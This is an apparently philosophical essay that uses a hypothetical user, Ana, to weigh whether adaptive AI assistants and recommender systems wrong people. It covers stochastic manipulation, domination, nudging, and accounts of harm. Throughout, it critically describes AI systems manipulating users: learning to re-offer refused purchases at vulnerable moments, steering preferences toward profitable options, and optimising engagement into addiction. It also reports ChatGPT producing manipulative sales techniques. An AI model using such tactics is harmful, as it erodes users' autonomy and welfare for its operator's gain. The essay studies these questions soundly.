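Asking whose interests an influence serves doesn't divide the cases neatly. Parents also raise children to take over the farm or keep the faith, partly for their own sake, and a company may profit by teaching someone to read. Judging whether Ana's year served her also requires some view of what is good for her. Whether furniture is better for her than local politics is a separate question from how she came to prefer it. Defenders of historical accounts have usually hoped to avoid such judgments, and Christman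 wanted a test that would apply whatever a person ended up valuing.

The historical test therefore can't work alone, and with these additions it allows comparisons rather than a simple yes or no. Ana's new interest in furniture compares well with the values most of us got from our parents, since she enjoys it and can drop it. Her loss of interest in the council compares less well, because a single system caused it, with nobody to contradict that system and for no purpose of hers. A six-year-old with the same assistant would fare worse than Ana on nearly every count.

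Smith and de Villiers-Botha's other requirement is that whoever shapes a person's values must be answerable for it. This requirement does not depend on a view of the good life. Ana argued with her mother about politics for years, and her mother sometimes gave way. Ana has never had such a conversation with anyone at the company and would not know whom to ask for.

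## The view that the wrong lies in unaccountable power over surroundings

The views covered so far judge the system's influence by facts about Ana: what she agreed to, how the system influenced her, and where her values came from. Some political philosophers look instead at the company behind her assistant. It can rearrange the surroundings of millions of people at will, and hardly anyone outside it can see or stop this. These philosophers would object to that power even if every customer were as happy with the results as Ana is.

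### Criticising the dealings or the structure

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) distinguishes two ways of criticising a social practice. Interactional criticism looks at the dealings between particular people or organisations and asks whether anyone wronged anyone else. It rests on claims that individuals have regardless of what the rest of society thinks. Structural criticism looks at the combined results of these dealings, including who ends up with power, knowledge and money, and how many small effects add up across a population. No individual has a claim to one particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together which distribution they want.

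Benn and Lazar think that control over digital surroundings is more like national self-determination than the abolition of slavery. An abolitionist was right about slavery whether or not anybody agreed, but someone campaigning for a nation's self-determination needs the nation's agreement, because imposing self-determination on people who don't want it makes no sense.

They accept that companies have deceived and spied on people, and that those people have good interactional complaints. But they think such complaints miss most of what is wrong with the ordinary business of collecting data, predicting behaviour and trying to change it. Their argument about consent shows why. Suppose Ana can use her assistant and share everything, use a private version that shares only what it needs to run, or use neither. A company may need data from as few as a fifth of its users to train a model that predicts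 the rest well. Once one user in five has agreed to share everything, Ana gains almost no privacy from the private version and gives up whatever the company offers for sharing. Her only real alternative is to avoid such services altogether, which is practical for few people. If consent counts only when there is a reasonable alternative, hers doesn't count. A clearer consent form would not help, because other people's decisions took away her alternative.

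This extends Barocas and Nissenbaum's point that a consenting minority can expose everyone else. It works best for predictions based on general patterns. But Ana's assistant also learns from Ana. A private version might never learn that she acts on reminders at nine o'clock, so her choice between the versions would still make some difference.

Benn and Lazar treat exploitation in a similar way. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so a company that offers her a free service in exchange for it hardly cheats her. They compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector who buys a full set and pays a great deal to assemble it does not obviously exploit any one seller. But together the sellers have given up something very valuable. If they could have bargained as a group, they would have asked for more money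 and a say in what the collector does with the picture.

### Small chances and large groups

Benn and Lazar argue that influence is manipulative, even when it isn't hidden, if it undermines people's power to decide, for instance by exploiting their emotions or passing whims. Manipulation wrongs people by overriding their will and by treating them as inferiors. How serious the wrong is depends on how likely the manipulation is to work and how much worse the resulting choice is than the one the person would otherwise have made.

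On both counts, Benn and Lazar think most people have little to complain about. The studies they cite, mostly from the 2010s, suggest that online advertising seldom changes what any one person does. The platforms' huge advertising revenues don't prove otherwise, because advertisers have to go where the audience is. When an ad does work, the person usually just buys a different product, and people are harder to sway when more is at stake. Even a changed vote makes almost no difference to the voter, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. If Ana's assistant gets her to spend slightly more on tools than she meant to, they would find it "hard to get too riled up".

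Benn and Lazar use the term *stochastic manipulation* for influence that has a small chance of swaying any one person but reliably sways some members of a large group. Suppose a company changes how it ranks political news for ten million voters, and this gives each voter a 1 in 200 chance of switching sides. About 50,000 of them will switch. If 50,000 people switch from a candidate who would have won by 5.04 million votes to 4.96 million, her rival wins by 5.01 million to 4.99 million. The company might predict the total quite accurately without being able to name a single person whose vote it changed.

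Benn and Lazar do not think the company gravely wrongs any of the 50,000. Applied to this example, their argument runs as follows:

1. If it is wrong to manipulate people, it is usually also wrong to try.
2. When a method has only a small chance of working, a success is not much worse than a failure. The company did the same thing in both cases, and luck did the rest.
3. Suppose that a voter who switched has as serious a complaint as someone whom a manipulator moved with a method that nearly always works.
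4. Then, by step 2, each of the 9,950,000 voters who did not switch has a complaint that is almost as serious.
5. That is implausible, so the supposition in step 3 must be false.

They accept that the effect on a voter's autonomy is just as great when the method was unlikely to work. But they think using such a method is less disrespectful, because using a near-certain one shows more contempt for a person's will.

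Step 2 is open to doubt. Most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the only difference was the victim's luck. The figure of 1 in 200 may also be misleading, because it is an average. The 50,000 might be people whom the new ranking was almost certain to move, perhaps because they were lonely or had just lost a job, while no one else was at risk of switching. If the company knows who they are, it is using a method likely to work on them, so the argument no longer softens their complaint. The argument therefore weakens as personalisation improves.

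Whether or not the argument succeeds, a few people at the company can decide a close election. Benn and Lazar object to that power however slight the wrong to each voter. They also worry that it damages trust. They ask us to imagine that some of our fellow citizens are human-looking robots that somebody else can reprogram. Even a very small number of them would make it hard to argue about politics in good faith. People tend to think that online influence works on others but not on themselves, so the suspicion does damage even where the influence fails. Only the companies know how well the influence works. Benn and Lazar compare this to a water supply that may be contaminated, where only one private firm can test the water and it keeps the results to itself.

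Stochastic manipulation can also concentrate power even when it leaves no individual worse off. In one of their examples, Amazon nudges shoppers towards products with its Prime badge. Each purchase may suit the shopper, but together the purchases help put Amazon's competitors out of business.

### Power that nobody uses

On the republican theory of freedom (unrelated to the American party), the company in the election example would have wronged people even if it had not used its power. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces the theory to ancient Rome, where a slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked all day but was still a slave, because he needed the master's permission. Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the power is used. People interfere with a choice if they remove an option, replace it with a different one, misrepresent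 it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Pettit counts agenda-setting as a way of removing an option, and manipulating someone's view of an option as a way of misrepresenting it.

Pettit had already applied the theory to Google and Facebook in an essay for the IAI website, *The Big Brotherhood of Digital Giants Is Taking Away Our Freedom*. His model is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do as she pleases. The law allows him to stop, so she is still under his control. Internet companies can likewise expose users' embarrassing searches or penalise them for careless spending, and users depend on the companies' goodwill not to. Moving to a competitor doesn't help, because it has the same power. Pettit compares this to letting Nora exchange Torvald for another husband.

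The essay is mostly about surveillance, but the definition of interference also covers changes to a person's surroundings. Ana's company could drop the city news from her feed tomorrow, hold back her brother's messages, or describe a rival's product unfairly. She is fairly sure it won't, but if her only protection is that the company doesn't want to, it dominates her even if it never does any of these things.

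This argument doesn't require evidence about how easily people change their minds, because withholding a message interferes with Ana even if her opinions stay the same. But it does depend on what would happen if the company withheld one. If Ana would soon discover the missing message and a court would make the company pay damages, the company can't interfere at will. It can change the order of her news much more freely, because she couldn't easily prove that the order had changed, and few people could say what the right order was.

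Pettit also limits the complaint to what he calls basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. His examples include managing one's affairs, communicating with others and having access to material resources. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Power over a person's letters, money and political news could threaten this, but the power to rank one furniture video above another does not.

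But it may be a mistake to assess these powers one at a time. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, argued that people are coming under government by algorithm, with no meaningful control over it. Danaher has since applied O'Shea's idea of micro-domination, which fits Ana's assistant rather well. In micro-domination, someone holds many powers over a person that are each trivial but together amount to serious domination.

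On the republican view, the company could keep influencing Ana without dominating her if it had to answer for what it did. Capasso, who applies Pettit's theory to digital nudges, concludes that freedom online requires democratic protection against control by others, not the absence of all manipulation. Similarly, *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people are truly free only if they can hold algorithms and their developers accountable.

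### Governing from inside a relationship

Lazar's later *Lecture I* (2024) develops the structural argument without relying on domination. Lazar thinks that nobody could remove every possibility of interference, and that "domination" combines three concerns better kept separate. These are liberty, understood as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it; whether people relate to one another as equals; and whether a community shapes the terms on which it lives.

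Lazar writes about the power of *algorithmic intermediaries*, systems that stand between people and adapt as they carry messages, goods or money from one to another. Most laws limit relationships from outside. The law forbids Ana to threaten her brother, for example, but otherwise leaves them to talk as they like. An intermediary shapes relationships from within, as when Ana's assistant becomes part of her friendships by drafting her letters, filtering the replies and deciding when to remind her to call.

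Human go-betweens have always had some of this power, as Iago does in *Othello*, but only over the few people they deal with. Languages and customs shape relationships on a far larger scale, but nobody can change them overnight. The head of a platform can change relationships on that scale overnight. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's feed so that politically polarising posts spread less.

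According to Lazar, this power is not bad in itself, and somebody has to use it. If nobody filters Ana's messages, fraudsters can reach her more easily. Deciding what people may do to one another through a system, and enforcing the decision, is a form of governing. As with governments, we should therefore ask what its holders use this power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. Lazar thinks that the board often decides reasonably and by an excellent procedure, but that it has no authority to govern because it exists only by Facebook's decision.

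The Pre-Emptopolis thought experiment is meant to show that the question of authority arises even without force. People there spend most of their lives inside software that makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody can steal, and a message that breaks the designers' rules never arrives. There are no laws to disobey and no police, but we would still want to know what gave the designers the right to decide what is forbidden. The inhabitants are in one way worse off than people under a bad law, who can break it in public so that others see them and perhaps join in.

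Lazar gives three reasons why individual consent can't make such power legitimate, even if people chose to join and can leave.

One person's refusal may change nothing, as when Ana picks the private version of her assistant. Her agreement then shows only that she would rather have a system's benefits than go without them. Some of what is at stake, such as a healthy supply of public information, also belongs to a community, and she can't give it up on her neighbours' behalf.

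The freedom to leave also depends on having somewhere acceptable to go. Choosing the better of two bad systems gives neither authority. If one system is well run, something other than the freedom to leave for a worse one must already have made it legitimate. Lazar adds that it would be odd if a badly run company gained the right to govern its users because a competitor had gone to the expense of governing well.

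Finally, a company can let all its customers freely accept or refuse its terms without giving them any say in what those terms are. The customers are then not its equals, and they don't control the terms they live under. Individual consent could protect at most their liberty, which is only one of Lazar's three concerns.

Lazar would give more weight to a chance to resist. If people could challenge a system from within with little personal sacrifice but didn't, that would suggest they accepted it to some degree. This allows a form of tacit consent after all, though a stricter one than staying subscribed.

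Lazar's case against consent has more force when Ana's assistant decides which strangers may write to her than when it suggests a chisel at eleven at night. Only the decision about strangers is governing, which Lazar holds to stricter standards than other uses of power. Lazar calls advertising "a more naked exercise of influence".

### The people who lose most

A structural account can give too little weight to the harm done to people whom continuous influence hurts badly. If a company uses software to infer that a fourteen-year-old feels useless, and shows her an advertisement for that reason, she has a complaint against the company. Her complaint doesn't depend on how many others saw the advertisement or on how society wants to distribute power.

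Benn and Lazar don't deny this. They say that targeting depressed people may be unacceptably manipulative, and that people whose view of the world changed drastically because of what platforms showed them have suffered a serious wrong. But they treat such cases as exceptional, and at this scale even rare harms affect many people. A system that seriously harms only one user in 10,000 will harm a thousand people if it has ten million users. A collective decision might not help them either, since most users could be content with a feed that seriously harms a small minority.

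Pettit's version does better here, because each dominated person has a complaint of her own. But on his version, the fourteen-year-old and Ana, who is enjoying her workshop, have much the same complaint. We need the interactional account to explain why the girl's case is so much worse.

### Newspapers, banks and cities

Editors, supermarkets, banks and employers can also rearrange people's options, so the view may condemn every large institution. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny have taken this objection further against the republican version of the view. They argue that any group of strangers could in theory combine against a person, so if possible interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated and nothing can be done about it.

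Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent who can interfere from the mere possibility of one. Ten million strangers have no shared plan for acting against Ana, so they have no power over her now, but the company that runs her assistant does. The reply covers groups that don't yet exist, not banks and employers. Pettit accepts that banks and employers dominate people when nothing checks them, which is why he wants laws to protect employees and consumers.

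Lazar also does not have to condemn all power over people's surroundings, because the standards that power must meet rise with the stakes, how much of life it covers and how few people control it. An editor controls a newspaper almost alone, but readers can put the paper down, whereas Ana's assistant is involved in most of her day.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to Lazar, Jørgensen (2023) accepts that older institutions have the same kind of power and thinks we should object to it there as well. Armrests can make it impossible to sleep on a park bench even if no rule forbids it. Into the 1880s, American law kept married women from having their own bank accounts without forbidding the accounts, because it treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person. Jørgensen would start with the rights of the people under such power, including a right to help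 shape the physical and digital places they live in. If that is correct, the view's wide reach doesn't count against it, but the view can't be a complaint about AI in particular.

### Who should have the power instead

Suppose voters decide that every feed must include some local politics. Somebody then has to pick the stories, decide how prominent they should be and check that companies comply. Whoever does this will have a good deal of power over what Ana reads.

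Benn and Lazar admit that they have no solution to this problem and call the situation "an impasse". They think that reducing misinformation would mean giving people information that is good for them whether they want it or not, which would give the platforms still more control. Letting one trusted platform manage everyone's privacy settings would do the same. In their view, giving governments access to people's digital lives would be even worse, because governments already have so much power, and governments are also bad at regulating technology. Breaking up the companies might start a race to the bottom, because only large ones can enforce common standards.

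Thinkers in the republican tradition have long worked on a version of this problem, because a state strong enough to stop citizens from dominating one another can also dominate them. Pettit proposes dividing power among bodies that check one another and giving citizens fixed ways to choose officials and challenge decisions. Having these powers does not enable the public to pick on an individual, just as following the rules of the road helps drivers avoid collisions without giving them a way to attack cyclists as a group.

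By analogy, an outside body could inspect the company's records and strike down a ranking rule for all users without being able to choose what Ana sees. Pettit's test for whether such checks are good enough is that people who lose a dispute should have good reason to think it was tough luck, and that the decision didn't depend on anyone's ill will or indifference. If Ana asked for more city news and was refused, she would need to know how the decision was made and that someone independent could have reversed it.

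Pettit presents this only as a sketch to show that the idea is coherent, and the sketch relies on courts, elections and a constitution. Lazar points out that algorithmic intermediaries operate across borders, so a national regulator can't represent all the people those intermediaries govern. The users of a global assistant share no parliament or court.

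## The view that designed surroundings raise no new moral problem

Whoever controls Ana's feed, whether a company, a regulator or a users' association, has to put her news in some order. Some people think this removes most of the worry. They argue that surroundings have always influenced people, that someone has often arranged them on purpose, and that an assistant that arranges them well is only doing what a good librarian does.

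The best-known version of this view comes from Thaler and Sunstein. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could choose the order she thinks would leave customers best off, a random order, or the order that would make them as obese as possible. Hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Thaler and Sunstein call the first policy libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because it leaves them free to choose something else.

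Their other main example is retirement saving. American employees usually had to fill in a form to join their employer's savings plan. In a study by Madrian and Shea, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. Neither rule is neutral, since each affects how many people save. An employer could instead make everybody decide, but that also affects enrolment, which falls between the other two levels. It also forces a decision on people who would rather not make one.

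### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to Ana's assistant, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people choose depends partly on how their options are arranged.
2. Options always have some arrangement, so anyone who presents them will influence the choice.
3. If nobody can avoid exerting an influence of this kind, it isn't wrong merely because it is an influence.
4. We should therefore ask which arrangement leaves people better off, as they themselves judge, while leaving them free to choose otherwise.
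5. An arrangement fitted to each person usually does better by that standard than one arrangement for everybody, especially when there is far too much for anyone to look through.
6. People choose this kind of help, keep using it and say they value it.
7. So a personalised, adaptive arrangement raises no moral problem that the cafeteria didn't already raise.

It is hard to dispute that online content needs some kind of filter, since nobody could look through all the videos on YouTube before choosing one. Listing the newest first is also a way of ranking them, and it favours whoever posts most often.

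The case for personalisation is also stronger than critics tend to admit. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) collects evidence that uniform measures often help the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Most households value reports on their energy use, but some would pay not to receive them. A measure can therefore change behaviour in the right direction on average and still leave people worse off overall. It would be better to send the energy reports only to households that want them and would benefit.

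Sunstein's more ambitious proposal is the *choice engine*, software that uses information about a person to recommend what to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and weighs under three pounds. A choice engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give the future too little weight. Gillingham and colleagues found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could point out the car that costs less over its lifetime and still let the buyer choose a different one.

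This evidence shows mainly that uniform measures serve some people badly. The claim that personalised measures would do better is mostly a forecast, and Sunstein usually writes that they "might". To help people who can't resist sugary drinks and leave everyone else alone, a system has to know who can't resist them, and that information would also be valuable to a drinks company that wanted to sell to them. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and got ten techniques, such as showing customers even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price.

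### From "some arrangement" to "this arrangement"

The cafeteria example itself shows that an arrangement isn't permissible just because some arrangement is unavoidable. The director has to put the food in some order, but it would be wrong for her to choose one that would make her customers obese.

The choices Ana's company can't avoid are also quite limited. It has to put her news in some order on Tuesday, but it doesn't have to base that order on what she read on Monday or test which order makes her less likely to cancel. It needs further reasons to do either. It may have good ones, since Ana probably wouldn't find an assistant very useful if it never learned anything.

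In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, a chapter of the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein points out that nature and the weather nudge people too, and concludes that it is pointless to object to nudging as such. That seems right, but we can't learn much from the weather about what people may do to one another. A man kept away from the pub by rain has nobody to complain to, but he can complain if his neighbour hoses down the path every evening to keep him at home, even though he gets no wetter than he would in the rain. Unplanned surroundings show that affecting someone's choices isn't enough to wrong them, but a planned effect of the same size may still be wrong.

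Customers can ask the designer of a fixed design, such as the cafeteria counter, to justify it. But like the speed hump, a fixed design doesn't follow people who ignore it.

An adaptive design can use a refusal to work out how to ask again. Whether that is objectionable depends on what the person refused. When Ana ignored the six o'clock reminder to ring her brother, she was refusing only the time, so moving the reminder to nine helped her do what she wanted. Suppose she also turns down a set of chisels three times because she doesn't want them, and the assistant learns to offer them just after a friend has praised her work. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy to avoid, but this one may get harder to avoid each time she refuses.

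But designing around people's resistance is sometimes a kindness. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi devised a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save a larger share of their pay each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, those who joined raised their savings rate from 3.5% to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. The plan works on people who wouldn't have saved more straight away. But they signed up knowing which way it would push them, and the plan did not change when someone tried to leave.

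Adaptation also weakens one of Thaler and Sunstein's tests for choosing between arrangements. When planners can't measure welfare directly, they can prefer the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out, because that suggests most people are satisfied with it. The test was already imperfect, since Thaler and Sunstein themselves think that defaults stick partly through inertia. It is much less reliable if a system has learned how to prevent opt-outs, for the same reason that Ana's staying would then be weak evidence of her consent.

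### Better off by whose judgement?

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure whether people were better off "as objectively as possible". They had in mind the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. Their 2008 book *Nudge* aimed instead to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". This wording answers the complaint that planners will impose their own tastes, but it isn't clear which of a person's judgements count.

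The economist Sugden (2017), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that *Nudge* switches between two readings of its promise to let people judge for themselves. On the first, a nudge is justified if it helps people make a choice they actually want to make, as when a dieter asks for the biscuits to be put away. This respects their judgement but covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein had in mind. The second reading covers many more cases by appealing to what people would prefer if they reasoned perfectly. Somebody else has to work out those preferences, so people do little of the judging themselves.

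Sunstein's reply, *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2017), distinguished three kinds of case. Sometimes people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them satisfy it, as a map helps a driver. Sometimes they have a self-control problem, and the nudge helps them overcome it. Sometimes they would be content with the result of any of several nudges, or the nudge itself creates the preference by which they later judge it.

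Ana's year includes all three. She wanted to ring her brother, so the reminder is easy to defend. The late-evening tools may involve a self-control problem, but if so, the assistant is making it worse. Her move from city news to furniture is a case where the influence may have produced the preference. She is happy with it, but she might have been just as happy if the feed had kept her reading about the council.

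Sugden's rejoinder concerned this last kind of case. A passage quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* describes a patient, Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way the doctor steers him. On Sunstein's reading, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision therefore makes him better off by his own judgement. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3*, a blog outline of the exchange (2019), gives the general point: if people's preferences depend on the context, we can't use those preferences to choose the context. Thaler and Sunstein had noticed much the same circularity in 2003, writing that planners can't select a starting point by asking what people choose if the choice depends on the starting point.

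Circularity matters more when the designer makes money from the result. Suppose Ana would be equally content with any of five hobbies, and furniture restoration sells the most tools. The company can steer her towards furniture and truthfully report that she is better off by her own judgement. One such decision seems harmless, like a shop recommending whichever of two equally good kettles earns it more. But Ana would often judge several options equally good, and the company would choose the one that favours it every time. If a cheaper hobby would have made her equally happy, she has lost the difference in price without any reason to feel dissatisfied.

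Appealing to what an ideally rational Ana would want doesn't remove the problem. According to *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges*, the appeal conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice and have no stable ranking to recover. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a 2026 reply to Sunstein, adds that a choice engine has to classify some of a person's wishes as biases and others as real preferences. Each recommendation Ana accepts also helps form the preferences behind her next choice. After some years the engine's recommendations match what she wants, and nobody can tell from this match whether her preferences came from her or from the engine.

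Sunstein can answer part of this. We don't need a complete picture of the ideal saver to reject a pension plan that differs from another only in its higher fees, and Sunstein would let the law restrict such options. But few choices about a feed are like this. If the choice is between showing someone furniture and showing them local politics, for example, neither option is simply a worse version of the other.

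An experiment by Benartzi and Thaler suggests a better way to ask people for their own judgement. They showed employees the range of retirement incomes to expect from three unlabelled investment portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others were the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Someone could similarly show Ana two unlabelled weeks of news, one from her feed and one chosen by a rule that ignored her purchases and renewals. She would still be answering in December, and may not judge as she would have in January, but at least she could not choose the company's feed simply because she was used to it.

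### Sunstein's later position

Sunstein does not now defend, and may never have defended, the idea that an influence is acceptable whenever people can opt out. *Manipulation* (2025) opens its discussion of definitions with eight cases. In the first, a social media platform's AI learns what each user will click on, to maximise engagement. Some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted, even though none of them has lost an option.

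Sunstein's main definition of manipulation, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Manipulation is presumptively wrong but can be justified, as when someone manipulates a spouse to protect her from a serious health risk. Sunstein still thinks most nudging is unobjectionable, and that concern for welfare or autonomy often requires it.

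The book proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), Sunstein says that this right should begin with egregious cases, in which people lose money or time without clearly realizing it. The example is a purchase with a hard-to-find term that commits the buyer to monthly payments. The host, Tyler Cowen, objected that this was simply fraud. Sunstein answered that it was almost like fraud, but only manipulation if the buyer could have read the term. He thinks the seller wronged the buyer even though the buyer was free to read the term and refuse.

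Sunstein has also come to doubt that people value whatever they choose. Next Big Idea Club's *You're Being Manipulated*, a summary of the book, describes a "Barbie Problem", in which people buy things they wish didn't exist because refusing would send the wrong signal. Its examples include some social media platforms, which people may join to avoid seeming out of touch. This weakens the premise that people must value such services because they use them, though it does so more for a network that all their friends use than for an assistant that Ana uses alone.

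In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) remains hopeful about choice engines but wants legal safeguards against designers who exploit people's biases, and says that illiberal AI is already "in place". A defender of the view can agree and still say that the moral problem isn't new, because manipulation is an old wrong and the law should treat it as one. That position is reasonable about the wrong itself but less convincing about how anyone would detect it. A hidden monthly charge appears on a bank statement, whereas nothing Ana receives shows that she has lost interest in the city budget.

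### Whether the fears exceed the effects

Some sceptics instead argue that these systems have much less control over people than critics fear. Facebook's experiment on emotions changed about one in every thousand words that users wrote. Sunstein cites research in which even vigorous efforts to inform car buyers about fuel economy did not change which cars they bought. If people are that hard to influence, a slightly different order of videos may have little effect.

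This claim is hard to reconcile with the argument from unavoidability, which rests on the premise that arrangements affect what people choose. Someone who relies on the jump from 49% to 86% can't also say that arrangements do almost nothing. The two can be partly reconciled if arrangements mostly affect decisions that people neglect or put off. But those decisions can be as important as saving for retirement, and much of what the assistant does concerns matters Ana doesn't think about at all.

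To test the sceptical claim, researchers could randomly give some people an adaptive assistant and others one that followed only their stated instructions, and compare them over a year or more. It would support the sceptics if the groups ended up with similar interests, spending and friendships, or if the differences soon faded once everyone had the same system. Differences that grew month by month and outlasted the system would count against them, particularly if they were largest where the company had trained the assistant to retain customers. (Experiments lasting weeks and months have begun to test parts of this.)

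An average effect close to zero would not be enough, because it could hide effects that differ between people, as Sunstein argues about calorie labels. A system might leave most people unchanged and seriously harm a few, or push some people towards politics and as many others away from it. The trial would have to be large enough to detect these differences. Even if it clearly found only small effects, the republican complaint about power that a company holds but doesn't use would still apply.

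### What follows from unavoidability

Even so, the argument from unavoidability defeats the common complaint that our surroundings influence us at all. That complaint would apply equally to every shop, school and newspaper, and to any replacement the critic proposed. The argument also defeats the complaint that somebody chose an arrangement with its effects in mind. A cafeteria director who knows how the order of the food affects her customers doesn't treat them with more respect by refusing to think about it.

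Critics therefore have to say what is wrong with a particular arrangement, and ideally name a better one. Ana's weekly summary has to arrive on some day. If Saturday is objectionable because she is less likely to open the settings page then, the company still need not pick the day she is most likely to cancel. It could ask her which day she wants. Thaler and Sunstein would point out that making people choose is also an arrangement, and that many people find it tiresome, but choosing a day would take Ana a few seconds.

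## Whether many small influences add up to a harm

The most direct objection to a particular arrangement is that it has harmed somebody. If a car breaks Ana's leg, it has plainly harmed her. But whatever her assistant did to her over the year, it did through hundreds of small changes, almost none of which she would have minded. The company can say that it never harmed her, because no single change was big enough to be a harm. Whether that is a good defence depends partly on what counts as harm.

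### Worse off than what?

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Zhou (2024) calls this the more traditional view in *What it means for an event to harm*. We compare the person's actual situation with a baseline, which is the situation she would have been in without the event.

This works for most injuries, but Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses cases that it gets wrong. One is a Wisconsin lawsuit from the 1920s over two fires that joined and burned down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so on the counterfactual account whoever lit the first one did no harm. Perry also repeats the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's point that the account can't distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. Ana might be better off today if her company had spent the year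 teaching her Italian, but it didn't harm her by not doing so.

Perry would compare the person's situation with an earlier one. On this historical baseline, something harms a person only if it leaves one of her interests worse off than before, as the fire did to the owner's interest in the house. Zhou defends a similar account. On this baseline, it is hard to explain why keeping a patient from recovering harms her, since she is no worse off than before. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that the patient has an interest in her body's natural tendency to heal, and that interfering with it may count as making things worse.

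Non-comparative accounts of harm need no baseline. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner, 2014) gives a definition on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state, whether or not she was better off before or would have been otherwise. In Shiffrin's version, a lasting harm, such as chronic pain, puts what a person is experiencing in conflict with her will.

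If a feed made a healthy teenager severely depressed, all these accounts would normally count that as harm. They give different answers about Ana. She is in no obviously bad state, so little about her situation counts as harm on the non-comparative account. On the historical account, some of her interests are doing better than in January and others worse. On the counterfactual account, the answer depends on how her year would otherwise have gone. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) addresses the problem that common accounts of harm count too much or too little. The counterfactual account seems to count too much, and the non-comparative account counts too little, at least where the influence is pleasant.

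### Whether lost autonomy is itself a harm

Perhaps Ana can be harmed even if she doesn't end up worse off. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harms, which come from the result of persuasion, from process harms, which come from the way it works. If an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm without a process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation also does process harm, because exploiting people's biases or misrepresenting information damages their autonomy or "cognitive integrity" whatever the outcome.

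They recommend paying more attention to the process, partly because outcomes are hard to foresee. Encouraging calorie counting helps one person reach a healthy weight and endangers another who is already underweight. They also point out that a long exchange with an AI system allows persuasion in small steps that users may not notice. Focusing on the process helps in Ana's case because we could criticise the Saturday timing of her weekly summary without working out how her year would have gone if it had come on Tuesdays.

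But it is unclear what she has lost each time. If the assistant tricks her into booking a dental appointment she was going to book the next morning anyway, it has wronged her without making her worse off. Perry holds that violating someone's rights need not involve harm of any kind. "Process harm" may sometimes be just another name for a wrong.

Some losses of autonomy seem to be harms. Perry starts from the work of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined someone wrongfully detaining a model on the day she would have won the Miss America Pageant and a million dollars. Feinberg thought the detention left her no worse off than before, so only the counterfactual account could explain the harm. Perry answers that the detention took away an opportunity she had before, and that losing a valuable option is already a setback to her autonomy. The setback would be the same if someone had innocently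 sent her to the wrong city.

Something similar could happen to Ana. Suppose the council asks residents to comment on closing the pool where she swims every week, but the notice appears in the city news that her feed has stopped showing her. She learns of the plan after the deadline. Her loss is less clear-cut than the one in the model because she was always free to look the notice up, but she had come to rely on the feed to tell her such things.

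Perry also allows that deliberately degrading people can be a harm in itself. Manipulation might sometimes be a harm of this kind. That is harder to argue for a message whose timing a system found by trial and error, because nobody intended anything by the timing.

So lost autonomy can be a harm, but a count of manipulative acts does not measure it. If the assistant tricked Ana three hundred times in the year, we know how often it wronged her but not how much worse off she is. To know that, we would have to find out what she lost because of the tricks, such as options she missed or a habit of judgment she gave up.

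### An extra minute every week

Time is easier to add up than autonomy. Suppose Ana used to watch videos for an hour a night, and each week her recommender adds one minute to her nightly viewing. She watches for 61 minutes a night in the first week and 112 in the fifty-second. Over the year, she watches an extra 7 × (1 + 2 + … + 52) = 7 × 1,378 = 9,646 minutes, or about 161 hours, which is roughly four working weeks.

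How much of this counts as extra depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Extra per night in week 52 | Extra over the year |
|---|---|---|
| The week before | 1 minute | 6 hours |
| The start of the year | 52 minutes | 161 hours |
| No system, and she would have stayed at an hour | 52 minutes | 161 hours |
| No system, and she would have cut down to half an hour from the first week | 82 minutes | 343 hours |
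| No system, but another service would have added half a minute a week | 26 minutes | 80 hours |
| No system, but another service would have added a minute a week | None | None |

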